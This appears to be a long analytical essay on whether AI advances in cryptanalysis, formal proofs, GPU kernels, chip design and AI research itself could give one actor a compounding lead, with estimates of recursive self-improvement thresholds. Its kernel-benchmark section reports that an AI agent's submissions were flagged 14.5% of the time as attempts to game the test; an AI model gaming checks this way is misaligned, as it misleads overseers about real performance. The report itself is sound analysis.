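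An actor with a secret algorithm for breaking a widely used public-key system could read any traffic it intercepts that the system protects, including old recordings. It could also forge signatures and pass off malicious software as a genuine update. The algorithm would be worth most to a state that already taps cables and stores what it collects. It would not expose plans that people discuss in person or keep on a computer with no network connection.

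A practical attack on a cipher is also easy to check, because a researcher can pick a random key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. The most dangerous attacks are therefore the best suited to automatic search.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes what the company had found by July. In the main result, Claude Mythos Preview worked for about 60 hours and found an unexploited symmetry in the mathematics behind HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The other targets are ciphers that repeat the same scrambling step, called a round, many times. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin.

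| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, the smallest version | about 2^64 operations | about 2^38 operations |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | impractical | 200 to 800 times faster, still impractical |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of messages | fewer than 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | more than 2^70 pairs of messages | practical |

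The HAWK attack is about 67 million times faster than the previous one. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers have withdrawn it from the US government's selection process. None of the attacks threatens a system in use, because HAWK was only a candidate and the other ciphers are safe with their full number of rounds.

The HAWK and AES attacks cost about $100,000 each, and the person who supervised the HAWK work was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. Many governments and companies could afford similar work if they had access to a good enough model. Checking results could also be a bottleneck. Claude found the AES attack in a week, but the attack is too slow to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

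On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a panel of cryptographers called the attack "galactic", their term for a method that has a theoretical advantage but needs far too much computation to be practical. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. Three accompanying papers support the security of this type of encryption.

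Two days later, three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026) and didn't name the systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, 2026). Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal" (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*).

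In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone with a working attack would have good reason to hide it. The disclosures do suggest that more than one company is making progress. They also gave the US government, which intercepts foreign traffic and protects its own, information that its rivals may not have.

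### How far new standards limit the damage

Defenders who suspect a weakness can switch to another algorithm, but switching is slow. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* says that a US order of June 2026 gives agencies until 2035 to adopt quantum-resistant encryption, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Parts of the internet have moved faster. According to Martin, ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually in combination with an older algorithm that an attacker would also have to break.

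Switching ciphers does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that some secrets are exposed whenever x + y > z, where x is the number of years messages must stay secret, y is the number of years the switch takes, and z is the number of years until an attack arrives. If diplomatic cables must stay secret for 25 years and a foreign ministry needs five years to switch, an attack discovered within the next 30 years would expose some cables that are still sensitive. A secret algorithm can keep producing intelligence long after everyone has stopped using the cipher it breaks, although the material gets older.

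### The lead that GCHQ kept secret

Researchers at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, first invented public-key cryptography in secret. In 1970 James Ellis showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

GCHQ kept the work secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published essentially the same method as Williamson's, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, essentially the same method as Cocks's. The agency had been two years ahead on the first method and four on the second. As far as outsiders know, it used neither in that time, partly because the calculations were demanding for the computers of the day. By the time GCHQ revealed in 1997 that it had found the methods first, other people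 had built companies and much of the internet's security on the published versions.

GCHQ's lead was worth so little partly because a method that lets strangers communicate becomes valuable when many of them use it, which is impossible if it stays secret. An attack on a cipher, by contrast, loses value when others find out about it. In 1974 IBM researchers working on a cipher for the American government discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, and kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). It stayed unpublished until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir described it in 1990. An attack can therefore stay secret much longer than GCHQ's lead lasted, although IBM used its knowledge mainly to make its own cipher stronger.

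Secrets of this kind are probably harder to keep now. OpenAI began its work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. Rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture led three computer scientists to rush out their own result, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result 73 days after OpenAI's. Many people were already trying to solve these famous problems, so an attack on an obscure cipher might stay secret for longer, though it would usually be worth less.

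### Proving software free of flaws

Proofs can also protect an actor's own systems. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, was correct. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years. Hardly anyone can devote that much labor to verifying ordinary software. The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is about 85 times as long as the seL4 proof. The two proofs use different languages and are not closely comparable, but AI can evidently now write formal proofs on the scale that large programs would require.

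One reader of Hilton's post went further and argued that a superhuman mathematician would almost by definition be a superhuman programmer, because under the Curry–Howard correspondence certain proofs are also programs. For example, a constructive proof that every list can be sorted contains a method for sorting lists. But somebody still has to write the specification, which is easy for sorting and hard for a hospital's records system.

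A proof of security covers only what is in its mathematical model. Anthropic has used Claude to find vulnerabilities in major cryptographic libraries that came from programming mistakes rather than flaws in the mathematics. Formal verification could remove many such mistakes, but it wouldn't stop an attacker who bribes an employee or steals a password.

Hilton expects superhuman mathematics to favour defence more than most scientific progress does, and gives formal verification as an example. Verified software protects whoever runs it, including rivals if its owner publishes it. A state could keep the software private to leave its rivals exposed, but its own companies and allies would also go without it unless the state shared it with them and risked a leak.

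### Optimisation and simulation

A better algorithm can greatly reduce the computation a task needs. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, splits a signal into its frequencies. For a million measurements it needs about 20 million steps, while the obvious method needs a trillion. If an actor had a secret algorithm that sped up calculations for logistics or aircraft design by that much, rivals could not easily match the advantage by using more chips.

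The results of 2026 are less useful than this. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is mainly bad news for anyone who wants better algorithms. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that, for many optimisation problems, the conjecture implies it is hard to get even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives. Knowing this may save researchers wasted effort, but it doesn't help them solve practical problems such as planning delivery routes.

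In October OpenAI also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says roughly that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. The disproof is a faster algorithm, but SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* notes that it has no immediate practical effect, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still be extremely slow. For instance, an algorithm that takes 2^(100√n) steps beats trying all 2^n possibilities only when n is above 10,000, and by then both need more than 2^10,000 steps.

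Engineers already use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, and a proof that the equations break down under a specially constructed force doesn't make their simulations any faster. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could lead to better models of turbulence and lift, which would be useful to an aircraft maker. But mathematicians say the AI's proof has not yet given them that insight. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, likewise told Mint that the new proof was unlikely to change how physicists work.

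### A theory of deep learning

The largest possible gain may come from mathematics about AI itself. Nobody can fully explain mathematically why deep learning, the method behind modern AI, works so well. Developers rely heavily on trial and error, which uses a lot of computing power. One reader of Hilton's post suggested that a superhuman mathematician could help developers design networks from principles or find better optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network during training.

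A theory that halved the computing power needed to train a given model would help its owner with training about as much as doubling its stock of chips. The owner could also use the theory without publishing anything or selling a product that reveals it. Such a secret might be easier to exploit than an attack on a cipher, and a company that trains large models would benefit from it immediately.

There is much less evidence for this route, using mathematics to make AI training more efficient, than for code-breaking. Nobody has stated a theorem that would make training twice as efficient if proved, whereas the Riemann Hypothesis has had a precise statement since 1859. How well a network learns depends partly on its data, and theorems about simplified networks may not hold for real ones. Researchers would still have to test any theory by training models, and the actors with the most computing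 power can run the most of these experiments.

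## Kernels, data centres and chips

A theory of deep learning would let its owner train AI with less computing power, but nobody has one yet. Companies already get a similar benefit from faster programs, better scheduling and better chips, and a computer can check much of that work. An actor can spend the computing power it saves on searching for further improvements. How much this adds to its lead depends on the size of the savings and on how quickly anyone can turn a better design into working hardware.

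### What a kernel's verifier measures

Training or running a language model means repeating a few operations, mainly matrix multiplications, a huge number of times, and each operation has its own kernel. Two kernels can do identical arithmetic at very different speeds, because a processor calculates much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. A good kernel splits a matrix into blocks that fit in the small, fast memory on the chip. It reuses each number as often as possible before replacing it, and fetches the next block while calculating with the current one.

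The verifier checks a kernel's output and its running time. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe the chip company Nvidia's careful version of this check, which uses 235 problems taken from real AI models. Their test program fixes the processor's clock speed, and clears its cache so that no kernel looks fast just because its data is already there. They still flagged 14.5% of an AI agent's submissions as attempts to game the test. They also dropped problems defined so loosely that the agent could get a large speed-up without writing a faster kernel.

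The benchmark compares each kernel with the shortest time the hardware allows. If a kernel needs F arithmetic operations and has to move M bytes, on a chip that can do at most R operations and move at most B bytes per second, its running time T satisfies

T ≥ max(F/R, M/B)

A chip that moves 8 terabytes per second needs at least a millisecond to move 8 gigabytes, however good the code is. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it reaches the hardware limit. The agent's median score was 0.732, so it beat the baseline comfortably but still had room to improve.

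Code that nobody has tuned has much more room for speedup. *SOLAR* (2026) estimates that ordinary programs in PyTorch, a popular library for AI research, take on average about 4 times as long as the theoretical minimum for single operations and about 55 times as long for whole models. The gap is larger for whole models partly because combining several operations in one kernel avoids writing intermediate results to memory and reading them back. Real kernels may never reach the theoretical minimum, though.

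*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* describes a search that ran for up to 24 hours on 100 TPUs, Google's AI chips, and cut the time for one step of computing on encrypted data from 10 milliseconds to 4. AlphaEvolve reused parameters that the old code had loaded repeatedly, split a large block of data so that the chip could load one part while working on another, and removed an unnecessary conversion between number formats. The last change saved almost half of the remaining time. Two other operations became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. A programmer still had to review the winning code, because no automatic method can yet confirm that it always does the same thing as the original.

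Expert advice also helps. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, made five kernels between 1.12 and 29.68 times as fast as the versions supplied for a contest. The range is wide probably because people had already tuned some of those versions better than others. Agents directed by experts wrote better kernels than agents working alone. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports beating well-known kernels without any hand-written GPU code, using about 1.9 billion tokens, but its agents also started with a set of reusable optimization skills. An actor can write such advice down once and use it in every later search.

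### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) lists several uses of the system inside the company:

- A new scheduling rule for data centres recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Jobs need both processors and memory, and a machine that has run out of one can't use what is left of the other. The rule packs the jobs so that less goes to waste.
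- A kernel for multiplying large matrices became 23% faster, which made the training of Google's Gemini models 1% shorter.
- A kernel for attention, the operation that relates the words of a text to each other, became up to 32.5% faster.
- AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the next generation of TPUs included a circuit the system had proposed. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better cache policies, the rules for what a fast memory discards when it is full. Similar work had previously taken people months.

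These are all Google's own figures. Outsiders can't check them, and the company chose which results to publish. It doesn't say how much speed or electricity the new circuit saves. The scheduling figure is somewhat more credible than the rest because the rule had been in use for over a year.

For an owner of a million chips, a 0.7% improvement is equivalent to 7,000 more chips, but it adds little to the owner's lead. An actor with ten times a rival's computing power would then have 10.07 times as much, even if the rival made no improvement.

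Size matters more for deciding whether a search is worth running. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, which is 24 million chip-hours. Shortening the run by 1% saves 240,000 chip-hours. A day's search on 100 chips uses 2,400, so the company saves a hundred times what the search uses, not counting the engineers and the language model. If the training run were a hundredth of the size, the same 1% improvement would save only as much as the search used. Searching for small improvements can therefore be worthwhile for actors with the most computing power even when it isn't for those with less.

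Smaller companies can get some of the same benefits by renting the tool. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, 2025). According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is a much bigger relative gain than Google reported for Gemini, perhaps because Google's engineers had already made most of the easy improvements to their own code.

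### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part takes. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967, and the formula that expresses it carries his name. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a share f of it goes to a part that someone makes s times as fast. That part now takes f/s, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The whole job is therefore faster by a factor of

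S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, S stays below 1/(1 − f).

Google's figures for Gemini can be used to calculate f, the kernel's share of training time. The saving, f(1 − 1/s), equals 0.01. If "23% faster" means that s is 1.23, f was about 5.3%. If it means that the kernel takes 23% less time, f was about 4.3%. So even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only 4 to 5%, and AlphaEvolve has already achieved about a fifth of that.

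The encryption step could have been sped up much more because a single kernel took 9.4 of its 10 milliseconds. Making that kernel infinitely fast would have made the whole step almost 17 times as fast. As the kernel improves, the other work takes up a larger share of the total time and limits further gains. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes a similar pattern within kernels, where each successful change moves the bottleneck elsewhere until the code reaches the limits of the hardware.

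Even if speeding up one kernel would shorten training only slightly, speeding up all of them could shorten it more. If kernels took up 90% of training time and an actor made every one of them 1.23 times as fast, training would be about 1.2 times as fast. This would take many separate searches, and some kernels have little room for improvement.

Some optimizations have improved results by orders of magnitude. A 2010 report by the US president's science advisers describes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. The gain was so large because the whole job was one calculation, so no other part limited the speedup, and because the early algorithms were far from the best possible. By contrast, a scheduler cannot recover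 more computing power than its data centres waste.

Chip design has also produced very large gains. In 2023 Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, estimated that the company's chips had become 1,000 times as fast at running AI in ten years. Simpler number formats contributed a factor of 16, more powerful instructions 12.5, and better manufacturing only about 2.5. In principle an automatic search could have proposed the simpler formats, but somebody would have had to train networks with them to find out whether the networks still learned. Simplifying the formats will not work for much longer, because some are already down to four bits.

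### What a computer can check at each stage of chip design

A chip goes through five main stages, which overlap because a problem with the layout can force designers to change the logic or even the architecture.

| Stage | What people produce | What a computer can check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | a plan of the chip's main parts | speed on simulated programs | what customers will want to run in three years |
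| Logic | code that describes each circuit | agreement with a trusted model | cases that nobody simulated |
| Verification | tests and proofs | how much of the design the tests cover | mistakes in the specification |
| Layout | positions of components and wires | estimated clock speed, area and power | differences between the estimates and real silicon |
| Fabrication | finished chips | actual speed, power and defects | rare faults and wear over the years |

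Fabricating a chip is the most trustworthy way to check its design, and by far the slowest. Designers can't patch a finished chip, so they have to find nearly all the mistakes beforehand. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) says that verification often accounts for more than half of total spending, and that a single tape-out, when a company sends its design to the factory, can cost tens of millions of dollars.

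Even the earlier checks are slow compared with those for kernels. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) presents an open system for running AI agents with chip-design tools, and notes that individual tasks take anywhere from milliseconds to days. An actor with a lot of computing power can test many designs at once, but must still wait for each test to finish before learning from the result.

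### Processors designed by agents

Krishna, Krishna and Chin work at Verkor, a company that builds AI agents for chip design. In March 2026 they reported that their system, Design Conductor, had turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours without human help. The processor runs at 1.48 GHz, below the target of 1.6 GHz. It scores 3,261 on CoreMark, a small benchmark for processor cores, about the same as an Intel Celeron from 2011.

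The system designed several versions all the way to the layout and compared them. When a test failed, it checked the processor's behaviour against a trusted simulator and found that the processor was carrying out instructions it should have skipped after a jump. It also made mistakes that a human engineer would be unlikely to make, such as reasoning that fewer lines of code would make a circuit faster, although the lines describe hardware that runs in parallel. It eventually corrected such errors using timing reports from the design tools.

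Design Conductor also needed a very precise specification. Its 219-word specification includes a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Krishna and colleagues found that without this limit, the system sometimes produced a significantly slower processor that still met the rest of the specification. This is another example of the specification gap, and it took an experienced designer to identify the missing limit.

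Verkor reported a layout file but no physical chip. The layout uses an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, which no factory runs, and it leaves out the cache memory. Some critics pointed out that designs for similar processors are public, so the language models may have seen them in training. The team considers this objection specious.

Verkor's next project was harder to copy from existing designs. In May, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data a language model keeps in memory while it writes. Google had announced the method six weeks earlier, and the team knew of no other hardware for it. The new system took about 80 hours to design the 125 MHz accelerator for an FPGA, a chip that users can rewire after manufacture.

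Most of the cost came from verification and reaching the target clock speed. Because Verkor had few simulation servers, it could test the accelerator with a complete language model only on texts of 64 tokens. Krishna and colleagues say a server farm could allow tests on texts of 32,000 tokens, so extra computing power would directly improve the check. Human review, which they call the major bottleneck, would remain.

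In the autumn, two university groups published work on out-of-order processors. These rearrange instructions to avoid waiting for data, which makes them much more complicated than Verkor's first processor. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) started from an open-source core that people at Berkeley had developed for more than a decade. In less than a month, their agents made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs and increased its area by 33%. The researchers had already spent many months on the system that directed the agents.

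The researchers first had the agents maximize the number of instructions the processor core completes per clock cycle. The agents did so with designs that needed a clock up to 2.5 times slower, which cancelled out the gain. The core became faster overall only after the researchers changed the target to running time. Each round of improvement then took about 41 hours, mostly for simulation and other checks.

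The result also depends on the manufacturing process. Factories keep the technical data for their modern processes confidential, so the agents worked with an old, open 130-nanometre process. When the researchers tried the finished design on a commercial 16-nanometre process, its slowest path, which limits the clock speed, was about 14% longer than in the original core. If it still completed 85% more instructions per cycle, it would be only about 1.6 times as fast as the original. A company that runs its own AI models and has an agreement with a factory could give its agents the confidential data. It would get this advantage through contracts and trust, which computing power can't replace.

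*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026), from the University of Tokyo, reports a similar problem with short tests. One change made the processor faster over ten rounds of CoreMark, but over 8,000 rounds it needed 10% more clock cycles. After 237 rounds, the processor entered a slower state and never left it. The researchers found this by running the design on an FPGA. For their final processor, such a test took about 25 minutes, including the time to prepare the FPGA, while simulation took almost four hours. A person supervised the project, set its goals and decided which work to approve.

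### The dispute over AlphaChip

People still disagree about whether AI is better than older software at placing a chip's large blocks, one of the most checkable parts of chip design. In 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that a system trained by reinforcement learning could place the blocks in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human experts. Google later named the system AlphaChip and says it has used it for several generations of TPUs.

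Critics doubt that it beats existing methods. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues in San Diego tried to reproduce the system and found that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, generally did better. The chip designer Igor Markov also argued that the *Nature* paper left out information needed for a fair comparison. Google replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had skipped the system's training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and stopped too soon. *Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand, with an addendum.

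Google's use of the system is good evidence that the system's layouts are adequate, but it doesn't show that older tools would have done worse with the same effort. Outsiders can't run that comparison because Google's chip designs are secret. If Google is right about why the reproduction failed, the method needs a lot of computing power and a collection of earlier chips to learn from, and few rivals have both.

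### What faster design cannot shorten

Verkor expects teams using systems like its own to finish even the most complex designs in 3 to 6 months, instead of 18 to 36. The table shows, in months, how this would change the schedule of a hypothetical but fairly typical programme for a new AI chip.

| Phase | Today | Design time halved | Design in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Making the first chips | 4 | 4 | 4 |
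| Testing and a corrected version | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Production, packaging and installation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 30 | 22 |

Halving the design time makes the programme 1.4 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same answer, with f = 24/42 and s = 2. Even if design took no time, the other phases would take 18 months, so the programme could be at most 2.3 times as fast. Better verification could also make the corrected version unnecessary, which might save several months.

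The main benefit of a shorter chip programme is that designers don't have to guess so far ahead. With a 42-month programme, they have to predict what kind of AI people will be running at the end of it. A shorter programme doesn't necessarily mean more frequent chips. Nvidia already aims to release a new generation every year, which is possible because its teams work on several at once.

It doesn't mean more chips either, because the number of chips depends on factories and their suppliers. A wafer, the silicon disc that a factory cuts into chips, goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. The most advanced factories need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and it sold fewer than 50 in 2024. New factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced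 AI chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

AI can help with some of this work. Google DeepMind reports that Substrate, a company working on chip manufacturing, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography simulations run several times as fast. But Substrate still has to build its machines and get them to work in a factory.

Finished processors also have to be packaged with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In 2024 TSMC was more than doubling its capacity for this kind of packaging and still couldn't meet demand. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. SK Hynix said in May 2024 that it had already sold almost everything it would produce in 2025, and two years later Krishna and colleagues still described memory as in short supply.

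The last requirement is electricity. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power plant completed in 2023 had asked to connect to the grid about five years earlier. A company can avoid the connection queue by putting gas turbines next to its data centre, but by 2025 makers of large turbines already had several years of orders to fill.

When the supply of wafers, memory and electricity is fixed, the quality of a chip design matters more than the speed of designing it. Suppose an actor can get enough of these for a million chips a year. A design that does 20% more work with the same supplies is equivalent to making another 200,000 chips a year, without a new factory. But if the design only speeds up arithmetic, the processor may spend the extra time waiting for memory. A rival with an even better design would still need a place in the factory's schedule to get any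 chips.

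## Whether a lead in AI research compounds

An actor that can't get more chips can still get more out of the ones it has by improving the software that trains its models. Much of this research is checkable, because a researcher who changes a training method can run it and see whether the model reaches the same score with less computing power. It is much harder to check whether the idea was the best one to try, or whether a gain on a small model will also appear on a large one.

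AI research is the most likely route from a narrow lead to a general one, because it produces better AI, which can do more of the next round of research. But most technologies have some feedback of this kind. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, for example. Whether a lead grows by itself depends on how strong the feedback is.

### How strong the feedback has to be

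In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If having 1% more researchers leads to 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. The elasticities multiply along a chain of causes.

Their simplest model tracks algorithmic efficiency, A, which rises as the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. The pace of improvement, Ȧ, depends on the number of researchers and on A itself. Past discoveries provide tools for new ones, but researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first.

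The elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A combines these two effects. If it is 1, doubling A doubles Ȧ, and efficiency keeps growing by the same percentage each year. Growth speeds up without extra staff if the elasticity is above 1, and slows unless the field keeps hiring if it is below 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1.

The next version of the model adds AI capability, C. Better algorithms raise C, and a more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. With staff and chips fixed, progress accelerates if

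(elasticity of Ȧ to A) + (elasticity of Ȧ to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It can happen while people still do some of the research, but full automation doesn't guarantee it, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

### 15% against 9%

To compare the model with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product has to exceed 1.

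- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes staff, chips for experiments and chips that run AI assistants. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- **The effect of algorithms on capability** is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same.
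- **The effect of capability on research effort** is the factor nobody has measured well. They therefore calculate how large it would have to be.

The threshold is 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by about 15%.

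Their rough estimate of the actual effect starts in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that fourfold gain is ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about a 9% increase in productivity per point.

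Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year and the company adds no staff or chips, the AI gains about 7 points, which raises research effort 1.9-fold. But keeping efficiency tripling has taken a threefold rise in effort each year, so progress would slow down.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as a few variations on the calculation show.

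| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Salaries are a third of research costs | 15% | 3% |
| The whole gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |

The second row accounts for research needing more than labour. If salaries are a third of the cost, which is one estimate for training a model, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect the effect per point to be rising, because early models barely helped with research.

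The last row uses a newer estimate that covers every source of algorithmic progress, not only the first stage of training, and would put AI research past the threshold already. But research effort may be growing faster than it used to, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. So the calibration is weak evidence that AI research is not yet self-sustaining, and better evidence that the threshold is fairly close.

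### A lead below the threshold

Below the threshold, an actor with more resources has a lead that doesn't widen by itself. Suppose the leader puts ten times as much into research as the follower, and both triple their effort every year. The follower will match the leader's current effort in ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1 years. In the model, the follower ends up about 2.1 years behind and stays there, even if it copies nothing. Stronger feedback makes those two years of progress worth more but doesn't lengthen the gap.

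*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes a threshold above which progress depends more and more on the level an actor has already reached, so the leader pulls away. In the paper's basic model, whether an actor crosses it depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one, compared with how quickly further progress gets harder. The paper finds that more computing power or staff can speed up research without moving it over the threshold. An actor with a lot of computing power can therefore be far ahead and improving fast without any compounding. It can also cross the threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate.

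### Better algorithms without a better economy

The loop needs only an AI that is good at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate this narrow capability from the broad capability that raises economic output. The condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate doesn't include broad capability, so AI research could keep speeding up while the rest of the economy changed little.

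AI research can accelerate while broad capability improves more slowly, if each improvement in algorithms adds less to broad capability than the last. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in eight months, then in six, then in four. If each doubling improves an AI's commercial judgement by half as much as the one before, its judgement improves more and more slowly. A shortage of data on business decisions could have this effect, because an algorithm can't learn much about those decisions if nobody has collected feedback on them.

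Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, mainly in software, games, mathematics and similar fields, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might still spread to other fields. For instance, an AI trying to raise benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with nearly everything.

Even a narrow acceleration may be brief. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt" and describe two ways it can end. In one, AI speeds up only part of the work. The part it can't improve then comes to use most of the computing power, and further gains shrink, as Amdahl's law predicts.

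An algorithm can also approach a natural limit. If kernels already run at half the speed the hardware allows, they can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, such as running existing models more efficiently. They expect it to help less with a network's basic architecture, where a proper test takes far more resources.

In one experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people have competed for years to train faster. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This result comes from one run, so it is weak evidence. If it is typical, an actor would gain very little by spending ten times as much on the same agents.

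### If AI did all the research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026) are more worried. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, but their main calculation is about a later stage, when AI does all AI research.

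At that stage, software that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Doubling A therefore doubles research labour, and only the return to research remains uncertain. Chan and colleagues call this return r, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r, based on the history of three areas of AI research, range from 1.2 to 1.9.

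To work out how quickly progress would accelerate, Chan and colleagues split r into λ/β. Here λ is the effect of more research labour on the pace of discovery, and β is how quickly discoveries get harder to make. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). The average estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the exponent is 0.39.

1. Each doubling of A makes growth 2^0.39, or about 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.
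2. Growth becomes ten times as fast after log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings.
3. At the recent pace, the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks, assuming r stays the same and nothing else holds research back.

The estimates of r are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. A λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast, even though Chan and colleagues note that researchers duplicate each other's work. Computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the effect attributed to researchers may be due to that growth.

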